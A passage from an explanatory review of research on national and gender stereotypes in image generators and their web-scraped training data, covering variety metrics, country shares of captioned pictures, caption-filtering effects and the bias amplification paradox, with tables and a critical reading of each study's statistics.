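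Inceptionv3 is a weak point, because it matches people's judgments of similarity less well than CLIP does. The models are also old by now.

### *GeoDiv*

In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite for variety. They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, 3 and 3.5 and FLUX.1 on prompts such as "a photo of a house in Nigeria", covering 16 countries and 10 subjects, including a car, a chair, a dog and a plate of food. Each model generated 250 pictures for each combination of country and subject, for a total of 160,000.

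They used a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instead of embeddings to analyze the pictures. The model answered questions about the object, such as whether a house had a flat or sloped roof, and about the background, such as the type of road. It also rated each picture from 1 to 5 for affluence (impoverished to luxurious) and maintenance (severely damaged to excellent).

The variety score for a question with $k$ possible answers is

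$$D = \frac{e^{H} - 1}{k - 1}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answers, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread. The score is 0 if every picture gets the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. If 90% of houses have flat roofs and 10% have sloped ones, $H$ is 0.325 and the score is $e^{0.325} - 1 \approx 0.38$.

Gemini agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 86% of 240 picture-question pairs. Basu and colleagues also recruited raters in 14 of the 16 countries to judge affluence and maintenance. The rank correlation between Gemini's ratings and theirs was 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance. They couldn't find enough participants in Turkey or Nigeria, so no local raters checked Gemini's ratings for Nigeria, which were among the lowest.

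The overall score for a country averages the variety in objects, backgrounds, affluence and maintenance:

| Country | Overall variety |
|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.411 |
| Colombia | 0.408 |
| Turkey | 0.405 |
| Spain | 0.405 |
| Nigeria | 0.388 |
| United States | 0.368 |
| United Kingdom | 0.365 |
| Japan | 0.362 |
| India | 0.337 |

India ranks last, but Japan, the UK and the United States are just above it, and three of the top four countries are usually counted as Southern. The published scores average 0.38 for the six Northern countries (counting South Korea) and 0.39 for the ten Southern ones. Basu and colleagues report weak negative correlations between variety and national wealth, −0.27 for total output and −0.28 for output per head. With only 16 countries, correlations that small could easily be due to chance.

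The reversal is clearest in the backgrounds, which were most varied for Indonesia (0.37) and Nigeria (0.36) and least varied for Italy (0.25), Spain and the UK (both 0.27). Variety did not consistently improve with newer models, since Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the highest overall variety and the newer FLUX.1 had the lowest.

These results need not contradict *DIG In*. The variety score measures how evenly the pictures are spread over a fixed list of answers, whereas *DIG In* measures how much of a region's real variety they cover. A country with very varied houses needs more varied pictures to do well on *DIG In*'s measure. The variety score is also highest when the spread is even, so a country gets the top score for affluence only if impoverished scenes are as common as luxurious ones. Britain's low score may therefore partly reflect a lack of British slums in the pictures, which isn't obviously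 a fault.

### Which countries look poor

The same data show a much clearer difference in how prosperous the pictures look. India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance, while Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK averaged 3.53 and 4.30. Across the four models, 77% of cars pictured in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those in the United States had a paved one. The gap was smaller for FLUX.1, which made nearly everything look polished.

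India, Nigeria and Colombia are poorer than Japan and the UK, so a gap in depicted affluence isn't by itself evidence of a stereotype. Basu and colleagues don't compare the ratings with actual living conditions. The lack of variety is stronger evidence, since India has many prosperous streets as well as poor ones.

For three of the models, the researchers also wrote prompts that specified different levels of affluence in India, and they generated more pictures for the levels that had been rare. Indian annotators then rated the old and new sets. Variety in affluence rose from 0.56 to 0.94 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 0.62 to 0.87 for Stable Diffusion 3, and from 0.52 to 0.88 for FLUX.1. The models could evidently depict a wealthier India when prompted to.

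This seems to conflict with *ViSAGe*, where pictures of rich and poor Bangladeshis looked much alike. The models here are newer than the Stable Diffusion 1.4 used in *ViSAGe*, and wealth may be easier to change in a picture of a house than in a portrait. Either way, the similarity of the Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures is weak evidence that current models ignore explicit requests about Southern countries.

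### Faithfulness and exaggeration in newer models

Several commercial models also do slightly worse for the Global South. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) tested six models, including GPT Image 1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, on 576 social activities, such as weddings, greetings and meals, in 16 countries. Language models listed what a picture of each activity should show. A vision-language model then described the generated pictures, and software counted the expected elements that appeared and the elements that didn't belong.

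A third component, exaggeration, is closer to stereotyping. It measures how much more strongly a generated picture matches a stereotypical description than real web photographs of the same activity do. Malakouti and colleagues averaged the three components into a faithfulness score, where 1 is best.

| Model | Faithfulness, North | Faithfulness, South | Exaggeration, North | Exaggeration, South |
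|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

All six models do better for the North on both measures, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the gaps are small, and for exaggeration they are about as large as the typical variation between countries within a bloc. The lists, which language models wrote, may also be less accurate or complete for Southern weddings than for Northern ones. Local raters accepted 90% of the listed elements, so the lists were mostly accurate, but omissions are harder to check.

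The Northern group consists of the United States, Spain, Italy, Germany and France, and the Southern group has 11 countries. The Southern average combines very different results. China was consistently among the best-depicted countries, alongside the United States and Germany, while Nigeria, South Africa and India were mostly in the lower half.

### Northern stereotypes

Image generators stereotype countries in the Global North too. Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave 88% of British houses brick walls. Urman and colleagues found that rewritten prompts reduced Switzerland largely to Alps, chalets and snow. A Swiss German evaluator in *Back to the Communities* gave low marks to pictures that presented Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss, much as a Kazakh evaluator complained of Kyrgyz, Mongolian and Uzbek elements in pictures of Kazakhstan.

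These cases show that a Northern country can have a narrow and inaccurate default, but that default may be easier to change than a Southern country's. Changing the prompt altered Stable Diffusion's pictures of the Swiss much more than its pictures of Ethiopians, even though the pictures of the Swiss were more skewed to begin with.

### Is North and South the right division?

The North-South divide matches the sameness scores better than wealth does. Saudi Arabia is many times richer per head than Ethiopia, yet their scores are almost identical (0.943 and 0.945). The score for Emiratis (0.895) is higher than for Albanians (0.868), who are much poorer. If wealth explained sameness, the Gulf states' scores should be closer to Western Europe's.

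A country's wealth matches how prosperous the scenes look better than the North-South divide does. In *GeoDiv*, the United Arab Emirates belongs with Japan and the UK on this measure, although most classifications put it in the South. Clothing seems to follow both wealth and region. Alsudais found that traditional dress in DALL-E 3 and Gemini pictures was associated with a country's World Bank income group, but was also disproportionately common for the Middle East and North Africa, a region that includes some very rich countries.

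Language may also explain the difference. The full title of *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025) proposes moving from a division between West and East to one centred on the English language. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' results, since all three of their Northern countries are English-speaking. It fits the *ViSAGe* results less well. Swedes have a similarity of only 0.760, lower than that of Americans, while Ugandans (0.952) and Ghanaians (0.912) have high similarities even though English is an official language in both countries.

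How alike the generated images of a country's people look varies along a gradient, rather than dividing neatly between North and South. Sub-Saharan Africa is at one end, Western Europe and the richer English-speaking countries are at the other, and South America and Eastern Europe are in between. The number and variety of pictures of each country's people in the training data could explain this, but a country's online presence is hard to separate from the size of its economy. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.82 between a country's total economic output and its share of the images in large training sets. They also found that a larger share didn't necessarily bring more variety.

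## Which countries and people the training data show

Outsiders can inspect the training data of some open models, but not of most leading commercial ones. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-2B-en, an open collection of about two billion pictures with English captions. DALL-E and Imagen were trained on closed collections, as Basu and colleagues note in *Where Do Images Come From?* The closed collections may well resemble the open ones, since developers can draw on the same web for both.

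According to *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), the developers of LAION and a similar collection, DataComp, used a program to search Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for pictures with alt text. Alt text is a short description meant for screen readers, though website owners often write it to rank higher in search engines. A filter then discarded pairs in which the picture and the text didn't seem to match. A third open collection, Conceptual Captions 12M (CC12M), comes from Google's own crawlers, and Google hasn't disclosed how they work.

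Alt text is a less complete guide to what newer models learn from, since many of them are trained on machine-written captions, which may leave out place names from the original web page.

### Finding the country in a caption

Basu and colleagues chose 20 common things, including houses, kitchens, roads, flags and wedding dresses. For each, they took up to a million captions from each of three English collections: DataComp, CC12M and Re-LAION, a cleaned-up version of LAION. None of the 20 is a person, so the results describe a country's surroundings more than its people.

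Place names are often ambiguous. "Buffalo" is a city and an animal, and there is a Cambridge in both England and Massachusetts. The method has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts the place name from the caption, if there is one. From "Jade Court Motor Lodge, hotel in Hokitika", it should extract "Hokitika".
2. A program finds the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a public database of places and their countries.
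3. The language model rereads the caption alongside those matches and picks a country, here New Zealand.
4. A separate classifier checks the picture and removes it if the thing isn't there. For example, a caption about a house may accompany a photograph of its owners.

Basu and colleagues tested the first three steps on captions whose country they knew. Precision is the share of the method's answers that were correct, and recall is the share of captions with a known country that the method found.

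| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 LAION captions labelled by hand | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| About 57,000 captions with a place name swapped in from GeoNames | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about ten low-GDP countries | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Simply searching captions for known place names had a precision of only 0.24 on the second set. The method did about as well on low-GDP countries as on the others, so its errors probably don't explain why some low-GDP countries appear so rarely, although Wikipedia sentences are tidier than alt text. The picture classifier had an F1 score of 0.88, a measure that combines precision and recall.

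### Where the located pictures come from

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the pictures that the method could link to a country, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In Re-LAION, the top 15 countries accounted for 77.2% of the captions linked to a country, and 12 of them were also in the top 15 for both DataComp and CC12M.

Basu and colleagues also translated Spanish, Japanese, Greek and Hindi captions from Re-LAION into English and ran the same method on them. The last column below gives each continent's approximate share of the world's population.

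| Continent | English | Spanish | Japanese | Greek | Hindi | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% | 18.0% | 14.7% | 20.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Europe | 30.8% | 40.9% | 10.3% | 47.4% | 3.0% | 9% |
| Asia | 16.7% | 11.0% | 70.4% | 21.6% | 92.6% | 59% |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 19% |
| South America | 1.6% | 26.4% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 5% |

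In the English captions, Africa's share is about a fifth of its share of the world's population. For Asia and South America, the ratio is somewhat under a third.

South America's share of the pictures rises from 1.6% in English to 26.4% in Spanish, so an English-only collection leaves out many South American pictures that are on the web. Africa's share stays below 4% in all five languages, but the four besides English are not widely spoken there. Arabic, French or Swahili captions might give a very different result.

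The correlation with total GDP, 0.82, was much higher than those with other national statistics, which in Re-LAION were 0.22 for GDP per head, 0.26 for population and 0.34 for the number of internet users. Houses were an exception, as their correlation with total GDP was just 0.28. Europe supplied 61% of the house pictures, perhaps because British estate agents put so many listings online.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, found a similar relationship in five collections, including captions from Wikipedia and Reddit. The rank correlation with GDP averaged 0.778. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the countries, so the size of the American share can't account for it. The United States came first in four of the five collections, but Iceland, with about 400,000 people, came first in CC12M, where Basu and colleagues had found the United States and the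 United Kingdom at the top. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Nayeem and Rafiei matched place names without a language model and didn't limit themselves to 20 things, and either difference could explain Iceland's rank.

### Comparison with real houses, cars and roads

Some countries have no coast, so an even split between countries would make little sense for pictures of beaches. Basu and colleagues therefore compared countries' shares of the Re-LAION pictures of eight things with real-world statistics. They counted a country as over-represented if its share of the pictures was at least 1.5 times its real share, and as under-represented if it was less than two-thirds of its real share. For example, a country with 3% of the world's households would be under-represented with less than 2% of the house pictures and over-represented with at least 4.5%.

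On average, 33.8% of countries were under-represented and 32.4% were over-represented. The United States was consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often under-represented. For houses, 47.5% of countries were under-represented and 14.5% were over-represented, and the figures for cars were similar.

The results for some other subjects are less convincing because the real-world statistics are poor proxies for how common those subjects are in each country. Pictures of jewellery were compared with jewellery exports, and 70.8% of countries were over-represented. If a few countries dominate that trade, nearly all the others will seem to have too many pictures. Pictures of mountains were compared with a country's average elevation, which doesn't depend on its size.

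### More pictures and more variety

Basu and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between each pair of pictures, divided by the number of pictures. The score is 1 if all the pictures are identical, and equals the number of pictures if every pair of different pictures has a similarity of 0. For two pictures with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is about 1.4.

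Countries with more pictures tended to have more varied ones, but the relationship was moderate, with an average rank correlation of 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp. The correlation also varied with what was pictured, from 0.93 for valleys to 0.25 for apartments in Re-LAION. These figures cover only countries with more than 100 pictures of a given thing, so they provide little information about the countries with the fewest.

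Re-LAION had 715 pictures of roads in Norway, with a Vendi score of 8.8, and only 274 of roads in Mexico, with a score of 14.0. The Norwegian pictures mostly showed roads through scenery, while the Mexican ones also included people and cars. But captions of the Mexican pictures often mentioned police and migrants, so some of the extra variety seems to come from news photographs. A high score doesn't mean the pictures give a fair impression of a country.

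### The people in LAION-400M

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in an older LAION collection. They could still download about 376 million of its roughly 400 million pictures. A detection program drew a box around each person, and they dropped boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high because gender was hard to recognise in them. That left about 200 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures, or 29% of those they downloaded. An annotator checked 200 pictures and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them.

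Classifiers trained mostly on examples where three vision-language models agreed labelled perceived gender and race or ethnicity. To check them, two annotators independently labelled 648 of the pictures. In this check, the gender classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes assigned a gender where the annotators saw too little to tell.

Race and ethnicity were much less certain. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.638 between the classifier and the annotators and 0.654 between the two annotators. The classifier therefore agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, but disagreements were common, especially about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

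About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. The classifier labelled about 28% of the people White, roughly four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group. It labelled more than half "unclear", so White people made up more than half of the rest. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar mix in CC12M, with somewhat more White people.

They then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of the matching pictures with its usual share.

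| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Men | +57% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People labelled Middle Eastern were thus about three times as common in these pictures as in the collection as a whole. Their captions were also the most negative. Software that rates the tone of words judged 40% of their non-neutral captions to be negative, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women.

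A person pictured with a crime word in the caption could be a victim, a police officer or an actor rather than a criminal. The way the researchers built the race classifier might also inflate the association. They found its training examples by searching captions for words linked to each group, such as country names. If captions mention a country mostly when it is in the news, the classifier may recognise a Middle Eastern man more readily in a news photo than in a holiday photo.

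Girrbach and colleagues also looked for themes that were unusually common for each group, using a vision-language model's descriptions of each person. The themes for Middle Eastern men included Islam, weapons and the military. Those for Black women included sports, beauty and poverty, and those for White women included pregnancy, flowers and surfing. The measure compares a theme's frequency in one group with its frequency overall, so a theme can be rare and still make the list, as "Mormonism" does for Latino men.

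### Which countries' people appear

Girrbach and colleagues also counted captions that contained a country's name or adjective, such as "France" or "French", and checked how many of the pictures showed a recognisable person.

| Country | Pictures | Pictures with a person | Share with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.78 million | 422,000 | 24% |
| France | 1.71 million | 469,000 | 27% |
| United States | 1.67 million | 603,000 | 36% |
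| India | 1.59 million | 602,000 | 38% |
| Australia | 0.78 million | 263,000 | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 0.66 million | 244,000 | 37% |

The United States ranks only third for all pictures, and the United Kingdom eleventh, probably because this count misses captions that name only a town or state. Basu and colleagues' method would assign most of those captions to the right country. Word matching can also count irrelevant pictures, because "French" appears in captions about French bulldogs and "china" can mean porcelain. The porcelain captions may partly explain why so few of the pictures counted for China show people.

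India has almost as many pictures of people in the training data as the United States, so not every country in the Global South has few pictures in total. But per resident, Australia has about 23 times as many as India.

### English captions and quality filters

Some of the imbalance arises after the crawl, when developers decide which pictures to keep. They usually use CLIP to compare each picture with its caption, and discard pairs with a low cosine similarity. LAION-2B-en used a threshold of 0.28, while DataComp keeps the top-scoring 30%. Hong and colleagues applied the DataComp threshold to 12.8 million unfiltered pairs and identified the caption language for a random 100,000. English captions passed far more often, as expected given that CLIP learned from English. The figures for the other languages and the shares after filtering are derived from their results.

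| Caption language | Share before | Pass rate | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.5% | 48% | about 57% |
| All others | 64.5% | about 20% | about 43% |

Even a collection with no language rule becomes mostly English. Pictures from non-Western websites also passed the filter less often, as did those from news sites outside the United States and Britain. Among English captions alone, the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller and sometimes disappeared, which suggests that language causes much of it. Some websites may also have better alt text.

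Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter often removes more of what was already scarce. In pictures with a single face, men outnumbered women by 42% before filtering and 64% after. Race followed the pattern less closely. Pictures that CLIP associated with Black faces passed most often, those it associated with Asian faces passed least often, and those it associated with White faces passed second least often.

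Some of the rejected pictures are good. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) translated the captions of 128 million image-caption pairs into English before filtering them. Most of the pairs that passed the filter had captions originally written in other languages. A CLIP model trained on the filtered pairs recognised everyday objects better in every region they tested, by 4.2 percentage points on average and 5.5 in Africa.

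Developers may keep selecting English data partly because of how they test their models. For *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained similar models on either English image-text pairs only or pairs from all languages, with the text translated into English. The English-only models scored higher on ImageNet, a standard test with mostly Western pictures (70.4% against 68.2%), so a developer who looked only at that test would choose the English data. But the same models were worse at recognising landmarks from around the world (43.8% against 49.5%), and one mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for Toronto's CN Tower.

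Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found that translated data improved ImageNet scores too. They filtered the translated pairs for quality, while Pouget and colleagues filtered very little, which may explain the difference. Both studies trained models that recognise pictures, so they show what data selection discards but not how it affects an image generator.

### Who took the photographs

A country can also have few pictures taken by its own residents. For *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for the names of 54 African countries and kept photographs with map coordinates. They did the same for four European countries, each similar in population to one of the African countries. Switzerland had 129,518 photographs, about 18 times as many as Sierra Leone's 7,303, although each country has between 8 and 9 million people. Finland had about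 40 times as many as the Central African Republic.

The researchers then examined 2,000 photographs per country and compared where each was taken with the home location on the photographer's profile. Foreigners took 2.7 times as many as locals in Sierra Leone, 3.7 times as many in the Central African Republic and 4.4 times as many in Djibouti. In Switzerland, Finland and Cyprus, locals took most of the photographs.

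The contrast with Europe was less clear in the full set of photographs. Foreigners outnumbered locals by 329% in Sierra Leone, but they also outnumbered locals in Switzerland, by 39%. Profiles are also an imperfect guide to who is local, since an emigrant visiting family in Freetown would count as a foreigner.

Naggita and colleagues expected the foreigners' photographs to show more nature, but they found almost no difference between the two continents. About 64% of the African photographs and 63% of the European ones showed nature, and about 90% of both showed public places. Private and indoor life is scarce in both, but the African countries have far fewer photographs overall. These categories are too broad to show whether foreigners photograph more stereotypical clothes or poorer streets, so the study is good evidence about who takes the pictures but only weak evidence about how that affects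 what the pictures show.

Searching by name alone can also return photographs from the wrong place. Of the photographs that matched "Chad" and had coordinates, 55% came from the United States and only 5% from Chad, presumably because Chad is also a man's name. A training program that learns from captions has the same problem.

### Pictures whose captions name no place

All the country shares leave out pictures whose captions give no location. Captions with no location made up 55.1% of those that Basu and colleagues sampled from Re-LAION, 57.6% of those from DataComp and 58.0% of those from CC12M. The proportion depends heavily on the subject. In Re-LAION, 13% of captions about islands gave no location, compared with 83% for kitchens and 88% for toilets.

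Pictures whose captions don't name a location may come from a different mix of countries than those whose captions do. If people leave out the location when they consider it ordinary, American and British kitchens could be even more common among the pictures without one. Captions can't show whether this is true, who took a picture, or whether it was taken in the place named.

Software that guesses a location from the picture alone isn't yet a good substitute. Basu and colleagues tested one such program, GeoCLIP, on pictures whose captions named a place. It identified the right country for 40% of houses but only 20% of kitchens, and the right continent for half of the kitchens. Commercial vision-language models may do better, but running them on whole collections would be expensive, and there are no known locations to check their answers against.

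## How far the training data explain the stereotypes

Training data could lead an image generator to depict a nationality stereotypically by default in two ways. One is scarcity, where the data contain few pictures of the group. The other is selective captioning, where the data may contain many pictures from a country, but those whose captions name the nationality differ from the rest. Collecting more pictures helps with scarcity but may not help with selective captioning.

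### Selective captioning

Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of people from some country, and 100 of them show traditional dress. The captions name the nationality in half of those 100, perhaps because the dress is why someone posted them, but in only 5% of the other 900.

| | Photographs | Captions that name the nationality | Photographs captioned with the nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
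| Traditional dress | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Other clothes | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9.5% | 95 |

Traditional dress appears in 50 of the 95 photographs captioned with the nationality, or about 53%. A model that learned this proportion exactly would show more than half of the people of that nationality in traditional dress, even though none of the captions is false. Ten times as many photographs captioned in the same way would still give 53% (500 of 950).

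The size of the effect depends on the ratio between the two captioning rates. If $p$ is the true share in traditional dress, $q$ the share among captioned photographs, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the captioning rates with and without traditional dress, then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r_1}{r_2}$$

The ratio of 10 in the example is invented. For gender, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) examined real LAION captions that mention a mechanic in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. The captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones, a ratio of about 2.3. With that ratio, traditional dress would rise from 10% to only about 20%. Nobody seems to have published the corresponding rates for nationality, so the real effect could be anywhere from small to very large. Machine-written captions might make it larger, because a captioning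 model can infer nationality only from what is in the image, such as a costume or a flag.

### Scarcity

A shortage of training images doesn't by itself favour a stereotype. If only ten pictures are labelled with a nationality, the share showing traditional dress may by chance be far from the true share, but it could as easily be too low as too high.

A model could make more systematic errors if it compensates for a lack of pictures with what it has learned about related words. Girrbach and colleagues point out that associations can spread between words that often share a caption. A model with few pictures captioned "Chadian" might therefore draw Chadians much as it draws "an African person". This would explain sameness and mix-ups, such as the Kyrgyz and Mongolian elements in pictures of Kazakhstan, better than it would explain a detail as specific as a sombrero.

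India's results suggest that a shortage of training pictures does not fully explain the stereotypes. India has about as many pictures of people in LAION-400M as the United States, yet *GeoDiv* ranked it last for variety in generated images. The comparison is loose because *GeoDiv* covered houses, cars and other subjects and tested models trained on other collections.

### Nationalities with fewer internet users

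Dehdashtian and colleagues compared their stereotype scores with the number of internet users in three countries and concluded that stereotypes are worse for nationalities with a smaller presence on the internet.

| Country | Internet users | Average stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| India | 881.3 million | 8 points |
| Mexico | 96.8 million | 25 points |
| Iran | 78.1 million | 44 points |

The three countries fall in the predicted order, but that would happen by chance one time in six. The sizes of the differences don't fit well either. India has nine times as many users as Mexico, and Mexico has only about a quarter more than Iran, yet the gap in scores between India and Mexico is about the same as the gap between Mexico and Iran.

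Counting users as a share of the population would reverse the result, since nearly nine in ten Iranians are online but only about six in ten Indians. Neither the number of users nor their share of the population is a good substitute for the number of captioned pictures, which Basu and colleagues found is only weakly related to the number of internet users. Iranians also write mostly in Persian, so an English-only collection would miss much of what they post. For these reasons, and because the scores depend partly on assumed real-world rates, the comparison is little evidence of a cause.

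Dehdashtian and colleagues also tested more directly what a model has learned. They took the network's first estimate, made from pure noise, and extended it to a full picture. This first estimate is close to an average of the training pictures that fit the prompt. For "an Iranian person", the extended estimate had a turban and a beard even when the picture FLUX.1 finally produced had neither. The estimates for Mexicans had a faint sombrero, and those for Indians had brightly coloured clothing such as an orange veil.

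This suggests that the model had learned the association and that later steps sometimes removed it. But these are a few examples judged by eye, and the developer of FLUX.1 hasn't released its training data, so outsiders can't check whether the pictures captioned "Iranian" look like this on average.

### Output narrower than the data

Basu and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained only on LAION-2B-en, generates pictures of a country that are as varied as its training pictures of that country. They generated 250 pictures for each combination of a country and one of their 20 common things, using prompts such as "photo of a car in India", and compared them with training pictures of the same thing and country. Captions are usually more detailed than such prompts, so they used only training pictures with captions of ten tokens (words or parts of words) or fewer.

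The training pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones, by the Vendi score. Basu and colleagues also used measures like the realism and diversity scores in *DIG In*. The generated cars, kitchens and roads scored moderate to high on realism but near zero on diversity, which means they looked believable but covered almost none of the variety in the training pictures.

Cars in India looked old and dilapidated in the generated pictures, although the training pictures showed a wide range of cars. The problem was much less noticeable for the United States. A lack of variety in the training pictures can't explain the stereotype in this case.

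The comparison still somewhat favours the training pictures, because they come from many captions, while all 250 generated pictures come from one prompt. Even a short caption can name a car model or a city. Web pictures also show things in many settings, and the generated ones were often close-ups. Generating one picture from each training caption would be a fairer test. The results also cover only things and places, and may not hold for pictures of people.

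### Predicting gender from captions

The broadest numerical link between data and output comes from Girrbach and colleagues' labels for LAION-400M. They took words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the collection. This left 2,261 words from one list and 356 from another. The procedure for each word was:

1. Find the captions that contain the word, and keep the pictures that show only women or only men.
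2. Calculate the share of these pictures that show women, $x$.
3. Generate pictures with a prompt such as "A picture of a sailor" until 100 of them show exactly one person of recognisable gender, or until the total reaches 500.
4. Calculate the share of the usable pictures that show women, $y$.

They then fitted a straight line, $y = a + bx$, across the words. $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in $y$ that the line accounts for, was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. They also measured how strongly a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M associated each word with photographs of women or men. For that model, $R^2$ was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the photographs. They conclude from these results that the data predict 60–70% of the gender bias in these models.

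An $R^2$ of 60–70% measures how well the data predict which words lean towards women or men. It doesn't mean that 60–70% of each imbalance comes from the data, and it is little help in judging whether the model exaggerates. Suppose women make up 40%, 50% and 60% of the training pictures for three words, and 20%, 50% and 80% of the generated ones. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1, even though the model has tripled each imbalance.

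The remaining 30–40% doesn't necessarily come from the model itself either. Labelling errors and words with several meanings weaken the fit, as does the choice of data, because these versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a later LAION collection that Girrbach and colleagues only assume is similar to the one they analysed. Fitting a curve instead of a line raised $R^2$ by only one to three percentage points.

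A good fit between LAION-400M and the output also doesn't prove that the dataset caused the stereotypes. These versions of Stable Diffusion use a CLIP text encoder that OpenAI trained on a dataset it hasn't released, and the encoder may have introduced similar associations. Both datasets come from the web, so LAION-400M could predict the output partly because it resembles the encoder's data.

Girrbach and colleagues couldn't establish a similar relationship for race or ethnicity. Too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white, and they call the results inconclusive. They didn't test nationality. A comparable study of nationality would check whether attributes are as common in training pictures as in generated ones. For example, it would compare how often sombreros appear in training pictures captioned "Mexican" and in generated pictures of "a Mexican person", and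 do the same for many other nationalities and attributes. This looks feasible because Girrbach and colleagues' descriptions of the people in LAION-400M often mention clothes.

### The bias amplification paradox

Training rewards a model for matching its data, yet generated pictures often look more skewed than the training pictures. Seshadri and colleagues call this the bias amplification paradox. They studied it in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with 62 occupations, generating 500 pictures for each combination of occupation and prompt. The four prompts included "A photo of the face of an engineer" and "A photo of an engineer at work".

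For comparison, they sampled 500 LAION pictures per occupation whose captions contained its name. CLIP labelled the gender in both sets, and they discarded pictures with more than one face or an uncertain label. If women make up $G$ per cent of the generated pictures and $T$ per cent of the training pictures, the amplification is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

For example, women made up 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. But the captions of many training pictures state the person's gender, and the prompts don't. When the comparison includes only training pictures without a gender word in the caption, the amplification is zero, because women made up 10% of those too.

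This is another effect of selective captioning. If 20% of the mechanics in a collection are women and captions state gender at the rates given above, women are only about 10% of the mechanics whose captions leave it out. A prompt for "a mechanic" resembles those captions. The tendency to mention exceptions in captions can therefore make the default for an unmarked prompt too male, just as it can make the default for a group too traditional.

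Some captions with the word "president" described heads of business associations or a basketball executive, while the prompt mostly produced images of heads of state. To reduce such mismatches, Seshadri and colleagues also selected the 500 captions per occupation whose text embeddings were closest to the prompt's. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over occupations and prompts.

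| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption with the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 points |

Matching the captions to the prompts removed about 65% of the apparent amplification. The remainder varied widely by prompt. For "A photo of the face of", amplification fell from 10.24 to 1.11 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For "A portrait photo of", it fell only from 17.57 to 8.72 points, leaving about half unexplained.

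Seshadri and colleagues then changed the prompts instead, using the training captions word for word. Amplification dropped to 0.68 points. Part of this drop is unsurprising, since nearly 60% of the captions stated the gender, and the model produced the stated gender 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which better indicates how closely the model followed its data when the prompt didn't specify gender. These captions could still contain clues such as clothes or activities.

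The result changes the explanation for the skew more than it changes what users see. Users who ask for an engineer still get women only 10% of the time, though women make up 25% of the engineers pictured in the training data. But most of this difference seems to arise because the prompt resembles only some of the training captions.

The study didn't cover race or nationality. Basu and colleagues took a step towards the same kind of matching by using short captions, and a large gap in variety remained. The findings are compatible, because a model can get the share of women right while drawing nearly the same woman each time.

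### Changing what the model learns from

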